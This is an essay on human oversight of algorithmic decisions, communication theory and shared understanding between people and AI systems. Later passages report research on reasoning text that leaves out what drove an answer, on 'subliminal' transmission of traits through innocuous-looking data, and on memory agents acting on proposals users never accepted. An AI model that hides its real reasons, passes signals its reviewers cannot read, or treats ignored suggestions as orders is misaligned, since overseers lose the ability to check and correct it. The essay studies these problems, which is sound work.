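People in ordinary offices now do the same kind of review when they use coding agents, which write and run software for them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approve 93 per cent of the permission requests they see. Most of these requests may be harmless, but someone who has approved hundreds of them may not read the next one, even if it would delete a database.

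Another Anthropic analysis suggests that experience changes how people supervise. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for experienced users. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and intervene when needed. That may be a better use of their attention, as long as they can stop the agent before it does something irreversible.

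### Screeners who overruled faulty scores

People in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have caught a machine's errors, which considerably weakens the sceptics' argument. When someone there calls to report possible child abuse or neglect, software estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. A call screener sees the score and recommends whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the scores.

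Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) reconstructed what those scores should have been and found that screeners were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners had changed their behaviour after the county introduced the tool, so they were using it, but selectively.

The screeners had information that many reviewers lack. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so a faulty score could conflict with what they already knew. The Michigan investigators often had only the same quarterly wage totals that the computer used. This difference supports the view that people contribute most when they have information the machine lacks.

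A hospital trial supports the same conclusion. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying its assessments, but their classifier could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The doctors also met the patients and could ask their own questions. The result makes wholesale copying unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the doctors caught every error.

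Green acknowledges the Allegheny study and sets it against a larger body of less encouraging research. That is a fair summary of the evidence, but it doesn't justify treating all reviewers alike. The study shows that ordinary staff, at work rather than in a laboratory, can tell some bad advice from good, though following a correctly calculated score isn't the same as making the right decision for a child.

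### What an effective reviewer needs

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that help explain why the screeners succeeded where others failed:

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or prevent its effects.
- Access to knowledge: they can learn enough about the system and the situation to recognise when they should intervene.
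- Self-control: they can act on their own judgement, which exhaustion, boredom or intimidation may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: they want to do what the role is for.

The Michigan investigators could reject a fraud finding but often lacked access to weekly wages. A reviewer with 1,440 cases per shift may have a working "refuse" button and good intentions, yet be too tired to concentrate. The professionals in the Commission's experiment could choose and knew the generic AI discriminated, but they were not necessarily trying to avoid discrimination. More training in how the algorithm works would not have helped any of them much.

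Bode and Watts propose similar requirements for weapons. Operators need to understand the situation and how the system works, including its weaknesses, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice of target. They would write these conditions into international law and prohibit weapons that cannot meet them. They also regard training as necessary but insufficient, because it cannot give an operator more time.

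Being responsible for an outcome also requires power, knowledge and self-control, so an organisation that fails to provide them weakens its claim to blame the reviewer. But these conditions come in degrees, and a manager can easily declare that a reviewer has "sufficient" time or knowledge, so the office needs to test whether the arrangement works.

The office could test its reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into their ordinary queue, without telling them which ones. Suppose it adds 100 wrong decisions and 900 correct ones over several weeks. If the reviewers reject 50 of the wrong decisions and nine of the correct ones, they catch half of the errors and wrongly reject 1 per cent of the correct decisions. The office could use these figures and the machine's error rate to work out whether review was worthwhile. The test would miss errors that nobody had thought to include, such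 as Michigan's averaged wages, so the office would also need to investigate some real cases from scratch.

### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Green would place the burden of proof on the institution. Before a public agency used an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify in writing why the algorithm was suitable and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight worked. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, adding a person would not make it acceptable. The agency would publish its justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the plan and approved it through a democratic process.

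Green doesn't want to abandon human judgement or ban all government algorithms. Some forms of review may work better than others. For example, people might have to give written reasons for overruling the machine's recommendation, or make a preliminary decision before they see it. The dermatologists who gave up correct answers had also made a preliminary decision, however. The agency would have to show that such measures helped its own staff with its own algorithm.

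This proposal addresses blame better than another warning to front-line staff would. In Michigan, the agency's leaders would have had to defend the averaging of wages before the agency used a computer to accuse anyone, and in Detroit, the police chief would have had to justify using a system that was usually wrong. The proposal would also reveal when an agency had praised an algorithm as more accurate than its staff while assuring the public that the same staff would correct it.

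The main difficulty is that agencies would produce much of the evidence themselves. They could choose easy test cases, or run the test with rested volunteers and then give the real reviewers 20 seconds per case. A long approval can also do harm by prolonging human mistakes that a good algorithm would prevent. An independent body could run the tests, and an agency could try the algorithm on past cases while it waits for approval.

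Tests of accuracy also can't settle whether a person should decide for reasons other than accuracy. If claimants have a right to put their case to a human being, they keep that right even if an experiment shows that software makes fewer errors. The public can still learn from the experiment how many more errors result from honoring the right, and whether the official who hears the case has any real chance of changing the result.

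Approval would also have to expire. Suppose an agency shows that its reviewers catch half of the errors made by software that is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Two years later, a new version is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. If the reviewers still catch half of the errors and still reverse 1 per cent of the correct decisions, the safeguard the public approved now creates more errors than it removes.

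## Why a new message needs shared understanding to get through

The wage totals that misled Michigan's investigators arrived exactly as employers had reported them, but didn't show how many weeks a claimant had worked. Every mixed pipeline depends on handovers like this one, and they are most likely to fail when something unplanned happens. Whoever notices it has to send a novel message, meaning a message about something that the sender and receiver have no agreed way to express.

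### Choosing from a list

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) deliberately leaves out meaning and describes the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. The sender selects the message from a set of possible messages, and the system has to work for every message in the set because its designers can't know which one the sender will choose. A transmitter turns the message into a signal, and a receiver normally reverses this step. Both ends therefore need the same set of messages and the same coding rule before anyone sends the first signal.

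Much can depend on this prior agreement. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, imagined a source with two possible messages, the word "Yes" and the full text of the King James Bible. One binary digit, or bit, is enough to choose between them. A receiver who gets the digit for the Bible and has a copy can look up the text, but someone without a copy couldn't work out a single verse from the signal.

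Weaver distinguished three problems of communication: how accurately the symbols arrive, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how effectively that meaning influences what the receiver does. Shannon's theory deals directly with the first. Weaver thought it also had consequences for the other two, since a meaning can't get through more accurately than the symbols that carry it. But the receiver can get every symbol correctly and still not understand the message.

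### A ninth situation

Suppose that software in the benefits office examines each claimant's records and sends its finding to the next step as three bits. Three bits allow 2³ = 8 combinations, and the designers have used them all:

| Code | What it means | What the next step does |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Income matches the declaration | Continues the payment |
| 001 | Income is higher than declared | Stops the payment |
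| 010 | Income is lower than declared | Raises the payment |
| 011 | The employer has sent no report | Writes to the employer |
| 100 | The claimant has moved abroad | Stops the payment |
| 101 | The claimant has died | Closes the case |
| 110 | The claimant has a new bank account | Updates the account |
| 111 | The claimant is in hospital | Extends all deadlines |

Then an employer reports the same wages twice. No code means this, so the software picks 001, the closest in meaning, because the reported total is higher than the declared one. The next step receives 001 and stops the payment. Nothing signals an error at that step, because 001 is a valid code that it has received many times.

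Error correction doesn't help, because it compares the signal that arrived with the signals the office could have sent, not with the claimant's actual circumstances. The office could guard against interference by sending each bit three times, so that 001 becomes 000 000 111. If one digit flips on the way and 000 010 111 arrives, the receiver takes the majority in each group and recovers 001. But 001 is still the wrong description of the claimant, and the repetition only makes its delivery more reliable.

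More capacity doesn't solve the problem either. With a fourth bit, the office would have eight spare codes, and the software could send one of them, say 1000, for the duplicated wages. The receiver would see that 1000 was not on the list but wouldn't know what it meant. This would still help, because an unknown code can prompt someone to ask a question. The designers could get the same benefit by reserving one code for "none of these" and sending such cases to a person with access to the full records. But the software would have to detect that a case is new, and a program that always picks the closest of eight matches will never use the spare code.

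The data processing inequality limits what later steps can learn from a machine's output. Here the receiver does worse than that limit requires, because it also draws a false conclusion from the output.

Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* mentions a similar failure, which destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. One team's software produced results in imperial units and passed them to another team's software, which expected metric units. The receiving program had no basis for rejecting them, because a number in the wrong unit looks like any other number.

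### How people come to share a code

Engineers can write down a code and install it at both ends, but nobody did that for human language. The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how signals can have meaning without a prior language to define them. One of his examples is the legend of Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church hangs out one lantern if British troops set off by land and two if they set off by sea, and Revere warns the countryside accordingly. Two lanterns for land and one for sea would have worked just as well. The sexton's rule for turning situations into signals only has to fit Revere's rule for turning signals into actions. In the benefits office, designers could assign eight codes to eight situations in 8! = 40,320 ways, all equally good as long as both steps use the same one.

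For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, and everyone knows that they do. The expectation may come from an explicit agreement, from precedent, or from one option seeming obvious. A new message has no agreement or precedent behind it, so the two parties can rely only on what seems obvious. If the sexton had seen troops leaving by both routes, he might have hung out three lanterns, hoping Revere would add one and two. But Revere might have concluded instead that the British had found a third route. The sexton's best choice depends on how he thinks Revere will interpret it. *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, an overview of mathematical work on this problem, attributes misunderstanding mainly to uncertainty about what the other party knows or believes.

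Psychologists who study conversation use the term "common ground" for the knowledge and assumptions that two people share and know they share. In an example from *Grounding in communication* (1991), Alan talks to Barbara about "my dogs" and means his feet. Barbara may hear both words perfectly and still think he means animals. Clark and Krych (2004) place such problems on a scale with four levels. At the lowest, the listener attends to the speaker's voice, and at the next, identifies the words. Error correction can help a listener identify the words, but Barbara has already done that and misunderstands what Alan means by them.

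People normally sort out such difficulties as they go along. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue in *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986) that speaker and listener work out a reference together. The speaker presents an expression, and the two then repair, expand or replace it until both accept that the listener has understood. In one recorded conversation, a visitor says they are staying until Monday. The other person, unsure which Monday, asks whether the visitor means a week from tomorrow, and the visitor confirms it. Speakers may also invite this help by saying a name with a rising tone to see whether the listener recognises it, giving a long description in instalments, or hesitating until the listener supplies the missing word.

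A listener usually shows acceptance by carrying on with the conversation. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that this doesn't prove the listener has understood, since the listener may be mistaken or pretending. In an automated pipeline, carrying on is no evidence that the message got through. The step that stops payments runs whenever it receives 001, whatever the previous step used that code to report.

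Asking people whether they understand doesn't fully establish that they do. In Weaver's example, Mr Y asks Mr X, "Do you now understand me?" and Mr X says that he certainly does, but he may have misunderstood the question. The problem is easier to see if the question is in Polish and the answer is in Japanese. In theory, Mr Y can never completely settle the matter by talking more. In practice, explanations make the difficulty tolerable if they use words whose meaning the two have already made clear through their actions. For example, two people can quickly establish the word for "yes" in an unfamiliar language.

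### Communicating without a shared language

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) ask how much two parties can achieve if they start with no common language. Their parties are an extraterrestrial called Alice and a human called Bob. If Alice used "left" where Bob used "right", "clockwise" where he used "anticlockwise", and so on for every related pair of words, they could have a long conversation that made sense to both and never discover the difference. Juba and Sudan therefore judge communication by whether Bob can get what he wants from the conversation, without requiring him to recover what Alice meant.

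Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extended this idea to goals of every kind. Their model has three parties:

- The user has a goal and needs help to achieve it.
- The server can help, but it may use any one of a large class of languages, and the user doesn't know which.
- The environment is everything else. It includes a referee, a rule that determines from the state of the environment whether the user has achieved the goal.

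For example, the user may be a computer that has to print a document on a printer whose format it doesn't know. The printer is the server, and the referee judges the goal achieved if the right pages come out. A server counts as helpful if some user could achieve the goal with it. The question is whether one user can succeed with every helpful server in the class, including those whose language it has never encountered.

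The answer depends on what Goldreich and colleagues call sensing, which is the user's own test of whether things are going well. A good test is both safe and viable. It is safe if it eventually gives a negative result whenever the user is making no progress, which a warning light stuck on green would never do. It is viable if the user has some way of working with the server that keeps the result positive, which is impossible if the light is stuck on red. Juba gives the example of someone controlling a warehouse robot remotely. A sensor with a view of the delivery point can confirm that a package has arrived. If something blocks the view, the test can still be viable, because the user can have the obstacle moved.

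The main theorem assumes that for every server in the class, some user strategy achieves the goal while a safe test gives positive results throughout. Under this assumption, a single strategy achieves the goal with all of those servers. The proof works by trial and error. The user lists all possible strategies, tries the first, and moves to the next when the test shows that it isn't working. With five possible printer formats, the computer would find the right one after at most four failed attempts, without needing to know what the printer's codes meant in any deeper sense.

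Juba reports that, for goals with a definite end, a strategy that works with a whole set of servers exists if and only if there is a test that is safe for that set and viable with every server in it. The "only if" part fails for goals that go on forever and allow any finite number of failures. For some of these, a user can succeed in the long run without any meaningful feedback. This is of little use to an office, which would have no way of knowing whether its failures were over.

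Juba and Sudan had already found a precise version of this limit for one goal, getting answers to hard computational problems. Bob has an ordinary computer, and Alice can solve any problem. With the help of any sufficiently powerful and helpful Alice, Bob can get reliable answers to every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time. This works because Alice can prove her answers by replying to a series of questions, and Bob can check her replies. For any problem outside PSPACE, and any method Bob might use, there is an Alice who would help someone who understood her but fails to help Bob. The problems a stranger can reliably help Bob solve are therefore exactly those whose answers he can verify.

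### The cost of starting from nothing

Trial and error can take a very long time. In Juba and Sudan's method, Bob's running time grows exponentially with the length of the shortest set of instructions for interpreting Alice, so each extra bit may double the search.

Goldreich and colleagues prove that no cleverer method can avoid this in general. They consider servers that ignore every message unless it begins with the right password. If the password has ℓ bits and the goal is impossible without the server's help, then for every user there is some password with which the user makes at least

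2^((ℓ − 3)/2)

errors. For a password of 43 bits, this is 2²⁰, or more than a million. A user who already knew the password would make none of these errors. Shared knowledge isn't strictly necessary for success in this model, but it can replace a million failed attempts.

Researchers have found ways to make the method more efficient. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2011) responds to the criticism that it was too inefficient by assuming that the server's designer had a certain population of users in mind and that the actual user can draw on a similar range of strategies. The user then does about as well as a typical member of that population. Juba describes another approach for old devices on a network that changes its data format. A device searches only for a short program that converts the old format into the new one, rather than searching through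 all possible formats.

Both approaches work by restoring some common ground. The first assumes that the user and server have similar expectations, and the second assumes that the new language is a small change to one the device can already interpret.

### When someone can check the result

If the sender and receiver don't share an understanding of a new message, someone can rely on it only if they can check the result. Who has to check depends on whose goal is at stake. A person who sends a document to an unfamiliar printer can look at the printed page. In the benefits office, the official needs the original records to check the finding, because the payment stops just as smoothly whether the finding is right or wrong.

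The method of Goldreich and colleagues corrects a misunderstanding only after it has caused a failure, which is acceptable if the failure wastes a sheet of paper but not if it results in a mistaken missile strike. Before an irreversible action, people need either a way to check for misunderstanding without carrying out the action or an understanding they have already established.

The mathematical model arguably describes a situation that hardly ever arises. The server in the model may use any language, whereas two colleagues in an office grew up in the same world and usually speak the same language. Goldreich and colleagues acknowledge this difference, noting that linguistics generally assumes a human conceptual scheme and a structured language, neither of which they assume. The worst-case overhead therefore doesn't apply to ordinary conversation. Experiments with people are a better guide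 to how much shared background can achieve and where it still falls short.

### Naming figures that have no name

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied how people talk about things they have no agreed expression for. Two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them, each with the same 12 tangram figures, abstract shapes that vaguely resemble people or animals. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order. The other, the matcher, had to put a shuffled set into the same order by listening and asking questions. As Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) recount, each pair did this six times with the same figures in different arrangements, and they could talk as much as they needed.

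At first, the directors gave long, tentative descriptions. One said that a figure "resembles someone that looks like they're trying to climb stairs" and then described the position of the feet. Another compared a figure to a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. Matchers accepted only 18 per cent of the initial descriptions straight away. After several exchanges, the description of the skating figure had shrunk to "the ice skater". On average, directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about eight in the sixth.

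Only eight pairs took part, but later experiments with many more people have found the same shortening. The pairs could create new expressions quickly because they had so much else in common. They had no name for the figure, but they both knew what skating was and could see the 12 candidates. The matcher could also ask a question whenever a description seemed to fit two figures or none. By the sixth round, "the ice skater" worked as well as the one-lantern signal for land, but only for the pair who had created it.

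Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested this last point in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989). They had other people listen to pairs doing the task and try to arrange the same figures. These overhearers heard everything the matchers heard but did worse, so the meaning wasn't entirely in the words. Those who joined at the third round did worse than those who had listened from the start. An overhearer couldn't ask which figure the director meant, and the pair moved on as soon as the matcher was satisfied. Overhearers still did far better than chance, so people who share a language can get a lot from words alone.

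Whoever receives a message at a later step in a pipeline is often like an overhearer who joined late. Suppose two caseworkers spend a morning on the duplicated wages and start to call them "ghost pay". Their note to the official says that the claimant has ghost pay in March. The caseworkers understand this, but the official might think the claimant was paid for a job that didn't exist, which would be fraud. A complete record of the morning's conversation would help, but the official might still have questions that the caseworkers never needed to ask each other.

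### What junior doctors thought they had passed on

The students had never seen the figures before, so they knew to be careful. Professionals discussing familiar matters may not notice the danger of being misunderstood. Vivian Chang and colleagues examined this in *Interns Overestimate the Effectiveness of Their Hand-off Communication* (2010). After junior paediatric doctors finished a period on call and briefed the doctors taking over about their patients, the researchers interviewed both groups and compared their accounts.

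When doctors handed over their patients, the most important piece of information about a patient did not get through in 60 per cent of cases, although the departing doctor believed it had. The doctors also disagreed about the reasons behind 60 per cent of the items. Both sides nevertheless rated the handovers highly.

The doctors successfully communicated 65 per cent of the tasks that someone had to do and 69 per cent of the advice on what might happen and how to respond, but only 38 per cent of the items of general knowledge about a patient. This may be because a doctor who is told to repeat a blood test knows what to do, while a remark that a child's breathing is "a bit worse than yesterday" is useful only to someone who knows how the child was breathing yesterday.

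These doctors had similar training, worked in the same place and could ask questions, and most of what they had to say was probably of a familiar kind. Some of the failures may have been omissions or lapses of memory, so the figures don't measure misunderstanding alone. But they show that a speaker's confidence is poor evidence that a message has got through. Speakers know what they mean and can easily overestimate how much of it their words convey.

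### A handover with a reply built in

Hospitals have reduced the damage by giving handovers a fixed structure. The best-known scheme, I-PASS, takes its name from the five parts of a handover:

- Illness severity: how sick the patient is.
- Patient summary: what has happened so far and what the plan is.
- Action list: what the next doctor has to do.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: what might go wrong and what to do about it.
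- Synthesis by receiver: the next doctor restates the main points and asks questions.

Amy Starmer and colleagues tested the scheme, together with training for the doctors, in nine hospitals (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014). They compared 10,740 admissions from before and after its introduction. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Handovers didn't take significantly longer.

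The study had no control group, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed to the improvement. But harm that doctors could not have prevented didn't fall significantly, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had healthier patients in the second period. We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from any one part of the programme, because the hospitals introduced it all at once.

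The first four parts give both doctors the same list of topics, so the receiver notices if one is missing. The last part requires the receiver to show acceptance, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe it, with more than a nod. This matters most for novel messages. A form has no heading for a problem its designers never thought of, but a doctor who restates the problem in their own words may reveal that they have mistaken it for a more familiar one. Restating is an imperfect test, because a person can repeat a phrase without understanding it. The sender learns more by asking what the receiver would do if, say, the child's temperature rose again at midnight.

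### New sentences and new concepts

An obvious objection is that every day people understand sentences they have never heard before, so a new message can't require prior agreement about that message.

The objection is correct, and it narrows the claim considerably. People who share a set of words and the rules for combining them can also understand all the combinations. For example, 20 names, ten verbs and 20 objects can form 4,000 simple sentences, and a listener who has learned those 50 words needs no separate agreement about each sentence. Weaver similarly distinguishes a man who picks one of a set of standard birthday telegrams from a man who composes his own message word by word.

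The office's three-bit code works like the birthday telegrams. Its designers agreed on eight complete messages, and nobody can take these apart to form a ninth. The code has no message for duplicated wages, but an official who reads in English that "the employer reported the March wages twice" understands it immediately, even if no employer has ever done this before, because the idea is already familiar to everyone in the office.

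Familiar words were enough to describe the tangram figures, but the students had to do more work to find which combination would pick out a shape. The task is harder still when the receiver lacks a distinction that the message depends on.

The word "information" in Shannon's theory is a good example. Weaver warns readers not to confuse it with meaning, because a meaningful message and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. Information here measures the sender's freedom in choosing a message. If all the possible messages are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number. Choosing among 16 short greetings therefore involves four bits, while choosing between "Yes" and the King James Bible involves only one.

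Someone with the ordinary idea of information could read that the first choice involves more information than the second and assume that the greetings are unusually detailed. Every word is familiar and the grammar is simple, so the reader has no reason to ask for help. Like the receiver that decoded 001 in the benefits office, the reader uses the closest thing they already have, and in both cases nothing in the message reveals the mistake.

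A definition can make a new concept much easier to understand. A reader who knows what a logarithm is can build the new concept from ideas they already share with the writer, so there is no sharp line between new concepts and new combinations of old ones. But Weaver thought that explanations are presumably never more than approximations to the ideas they explain, and a reader who has only the approximation will have trouble seeing what is missing. Working through a case tests whether the reader has understood. A reader who still thinks that choosing the Bible must involve more bits than choosing a greeting hasn't yet understood the definition.

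People do learn new concepts, largely through examples, mistakes and correction. This takes time and requires someone or something that can show learners when they are wrong. The difficult case is therefore a new concept that the receiver can easily mistake for an old one, when nothing reveals the mistake before it matters.

Suppose a caseworker finds that a claimant's partner takes her wages and decides what she may spend. Her record correctly shows the income, but she doesn't control it. The caseworker writes to the official that "she has no access to her own earnings". If the official has no concept of this kind of abuse, the sentence still makes sense as a report of a problem with her bank. The official confirms that the message is clear and sends a letter to the couple's address explaining how to reset a password.

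## How much understanding people and AI systems share

When the caseworker reported that a claimant had no access to her earnings, the official took this for a banking problem, even though the two worked in the same office. Language models lack that shared setting, but they learned from human writing, so they share people's words and much of their general knowledge. Researchers have repeated the tangram task with a model as one of the partners to find out whether this is enough to agree on something new.

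### Describing figures to an AI partner

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) paired people with each other, people with OpenAI's GPT-5, and GPT-5 with a copy of itself. The partners took turns describing one of ten figures for the other to pick out, and both then learned whether the choice was right. Each figure came up five times. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 and pictures of baskets. In each of four rounds, one partner described 12 baskets and the other had to find them among 16. The partners could discuss the baskets as much as they liked.

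| Pair | Correct choices, tangrams (first to last block) | Correct choices, baskets (first to last round) |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 80% to over 90% |
| Two copies of the model | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% |
| A person and the model | 54% to 70% | Model describing: 85%, then falling by about 15 points a round. Person describing: lowest of all at first, with no improvement |

People paired with other people improved in both experiments, and their tangram descriptions shrank from 20 words to six. Pairs of a person and an AI did much worse. People mostly compared a figure to something familiar, whereas GPT-5 listed the triangles and diamonds in it. When a person proposed a short name, the model often failed to adopt it. In the basket experiment, some people at first asked the model to clarify and then gave up.

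Style explains only a small part of the difference. Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short comparisons, as people do. Its messages became as short as a human partner's, and 59 per cent of its partners took it for a person. Even so, pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 made far more mistakes than pairs of people. Jones and colleagues suspect that partners need similar ways of interpreting a picture before they can build on each other's descriptions.

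The experiments disagree about pairs of models, perhaps because Zeng and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning. With reasoning on, two copies of GPT-5.2 got between 83 and 100 per cent right in every round, though each version was run only once or twice. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, also tested in only one or two runs, never got above 63 per cent together. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even if two copies of the same model understand a message, an office can't assume that its staff or another company's model will.

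### Reading more than the literal hint

Researchers had found a similar problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. A player can hint at a partner's cards only by naming a colour or a number. By 2020, agents that had practised with copies of themselves scored very well together but often failed with independently trained partners, because they had developed conventions that those partners did not share. Other-Play, a training method also from 2020, discouraged such conventions, and its agents scored higher with people. Off-Belief Learning (2021) let researchers set how much an agent infers from its partner's moves.

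Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much less often plays fail than the visible cards and a literal reading of the hints imply. If these imply that certain plays will fail 40 per cent of the time, but only 15 per cent fail, the gap is 25 percentage points. In games between people, the gap was 26 points. The cards that people played failed 5 per cent of the time, while the card that looked safest on a literal reading would have failed 16 per cent of the time.

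The partner's design made a large difference. In games people played with three AI agents for a 2017 study, their plays appeared to have about the same chance of failing with each agent, 38 to 41 per cent. But the plays failed 14 per cent of the time with one agent that chose hints by reasoning about what the person would do, and 34 per cent of the time with the agent that didn't. Two participants supplied more than half of these plays, although the contrast also appeared when comparing the same people's games with different agents. A gap between the apparent risk and the actual failure rate shows that the hints carried extra information, but not necessarily that both players knew a convention, since a partner who just points to playable cards also produces a gap.

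Fairly simple software can share some understanding with people if its designers know in advance what people will infer from a message. This is easy to predict in the card game Hanabi, because a hint is nearly always about which card to play or keep.

### Guessing instead of asking

People can ask a language model for almost anything, and their instructions often leave something out. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real conversations with earlier OpenAI models. The models asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, about as rarely as people who played the assistant in a comparison dataset. But users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns with a model and only 3 per cent with a human assistant. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In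 one dataset, the chance that a user would try to correct a misunderstanding rose from 12 to 30 per cent if they had also tried to in their previous message.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a model gets its instructions bit by bit. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting only at the end, the model may already have answered "three hours" and must abandon that answer. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90 per cent when models got the whole instruction at once to 65 per cent when a simulated user revealed it over several messages. By the end the models had all the information they needed, but they had made assumptions early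 and relied on them too heavily.

More recent work suggests that this problem can be at least partly fixed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between what users intend and what models take them to intend, rather than to a lack of ability (*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2026). Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small models to answer in a gradual conversation as they would if they had known everything at the start, and the models then reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance (*Found in Conversation*, 2026). The best models available in May 2026 still did worse in gradual conversations than with a single message.

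Training models to ask more questions may have a drawback. *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that answering a model's questions may make people feel understood, and so less inclined to check its answer. A model can ask a good question about a claimant's income and still make a mistake in the calculation that follows.

### How an ignored suggestion becomes an instruction

Misunderstandings can last much longer when an agent keeps a memory. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers to decline all future sales pitches without checking with the user first. The user either accepts or changes the subject. When another pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it without checking only if the user accepted the offer.

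The researchers built 160 scenarios of this kind and tested agents with several memory systems. An agent passed only if it acted where the user had agreed and asked where the user had ignored the offer. The best combination of agent and memory system passed 23 per cent of the time. When agents were given the whole conversation, none passed more than 14 per cent of the time. Reminding agents of their own proposals often made the results worse, and one agent went from acting on 26 per cent of ignored proposals to acting on 53 per cent. A label showing whether the user had accepted a proposal did help, raising another agent's pass rate from 7 to 41 per cent.

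These agents ran on smaller, cheaper models, so the rates may be worse than those of the best agents. But the error is serious for human control. Suppose an agent in the benefits office suggests stopping payments without a phone call whenever undeclared income exceeds £500, and the official, busy with something else, doesn't reply. If the agent records the suggestion in its memory as office practice, it may treat it as an order from a person at every later step. The researchers propose a separate record of what people have accepted, which the agent must consult before any consequential action.

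Agents also lose information when they pass work to each other. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) cites a finding that models that do well alone can do worse when they collaborate. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of agents four puzzles in which each agent lacked information or tools that the other had. The pairs succeeded in 60.5 per cent of 400 attempts, ranging from 34 per cent with tangrams to 80 per cent when they compared two versions of a scene. They often repeated an approach that had already failed. Instructions aimed at the most common failures raised the success rate to 70.5 per cent. The agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

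### What readable text can leave out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but people can't rely on this text to check what a model has understood, because it may leave out what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. An official could therefore read an agent's reasons for suspecting a claimant, find each one sensible, and still not learn why the agent picked that claimant.

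Information can also pass between models in a form that people can't read. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model with a particular trait, such as a liking for owls, generates data with no apparent connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers can acquire the same liking. A reviewer who looked through the numbers would find nothing wrong, because their effect depends on which model is trained on them. The effect largely disappears unless the two models have the same or a closely related origin.

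### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The best evidence that people can learn something new from an AI system comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people didn't.

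Researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it rated lower, and searched its internal activity for patterns that were stronger in the preferred line. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and put it through two tests. The teaching test checked whether example positions helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose the right move in new positions, and it removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The novelty test checked whether the pattern fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones, and it removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. About 175 out of every 10,000 candidates passed both. Many of the rejected patterns were already familiar or applied to only one position, so these figures don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

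Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and the researchers had no adequate names for them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
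| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, so White can safely sacrifice the queen several moves later. Without the detour, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster understood this apparently pointless detour after seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

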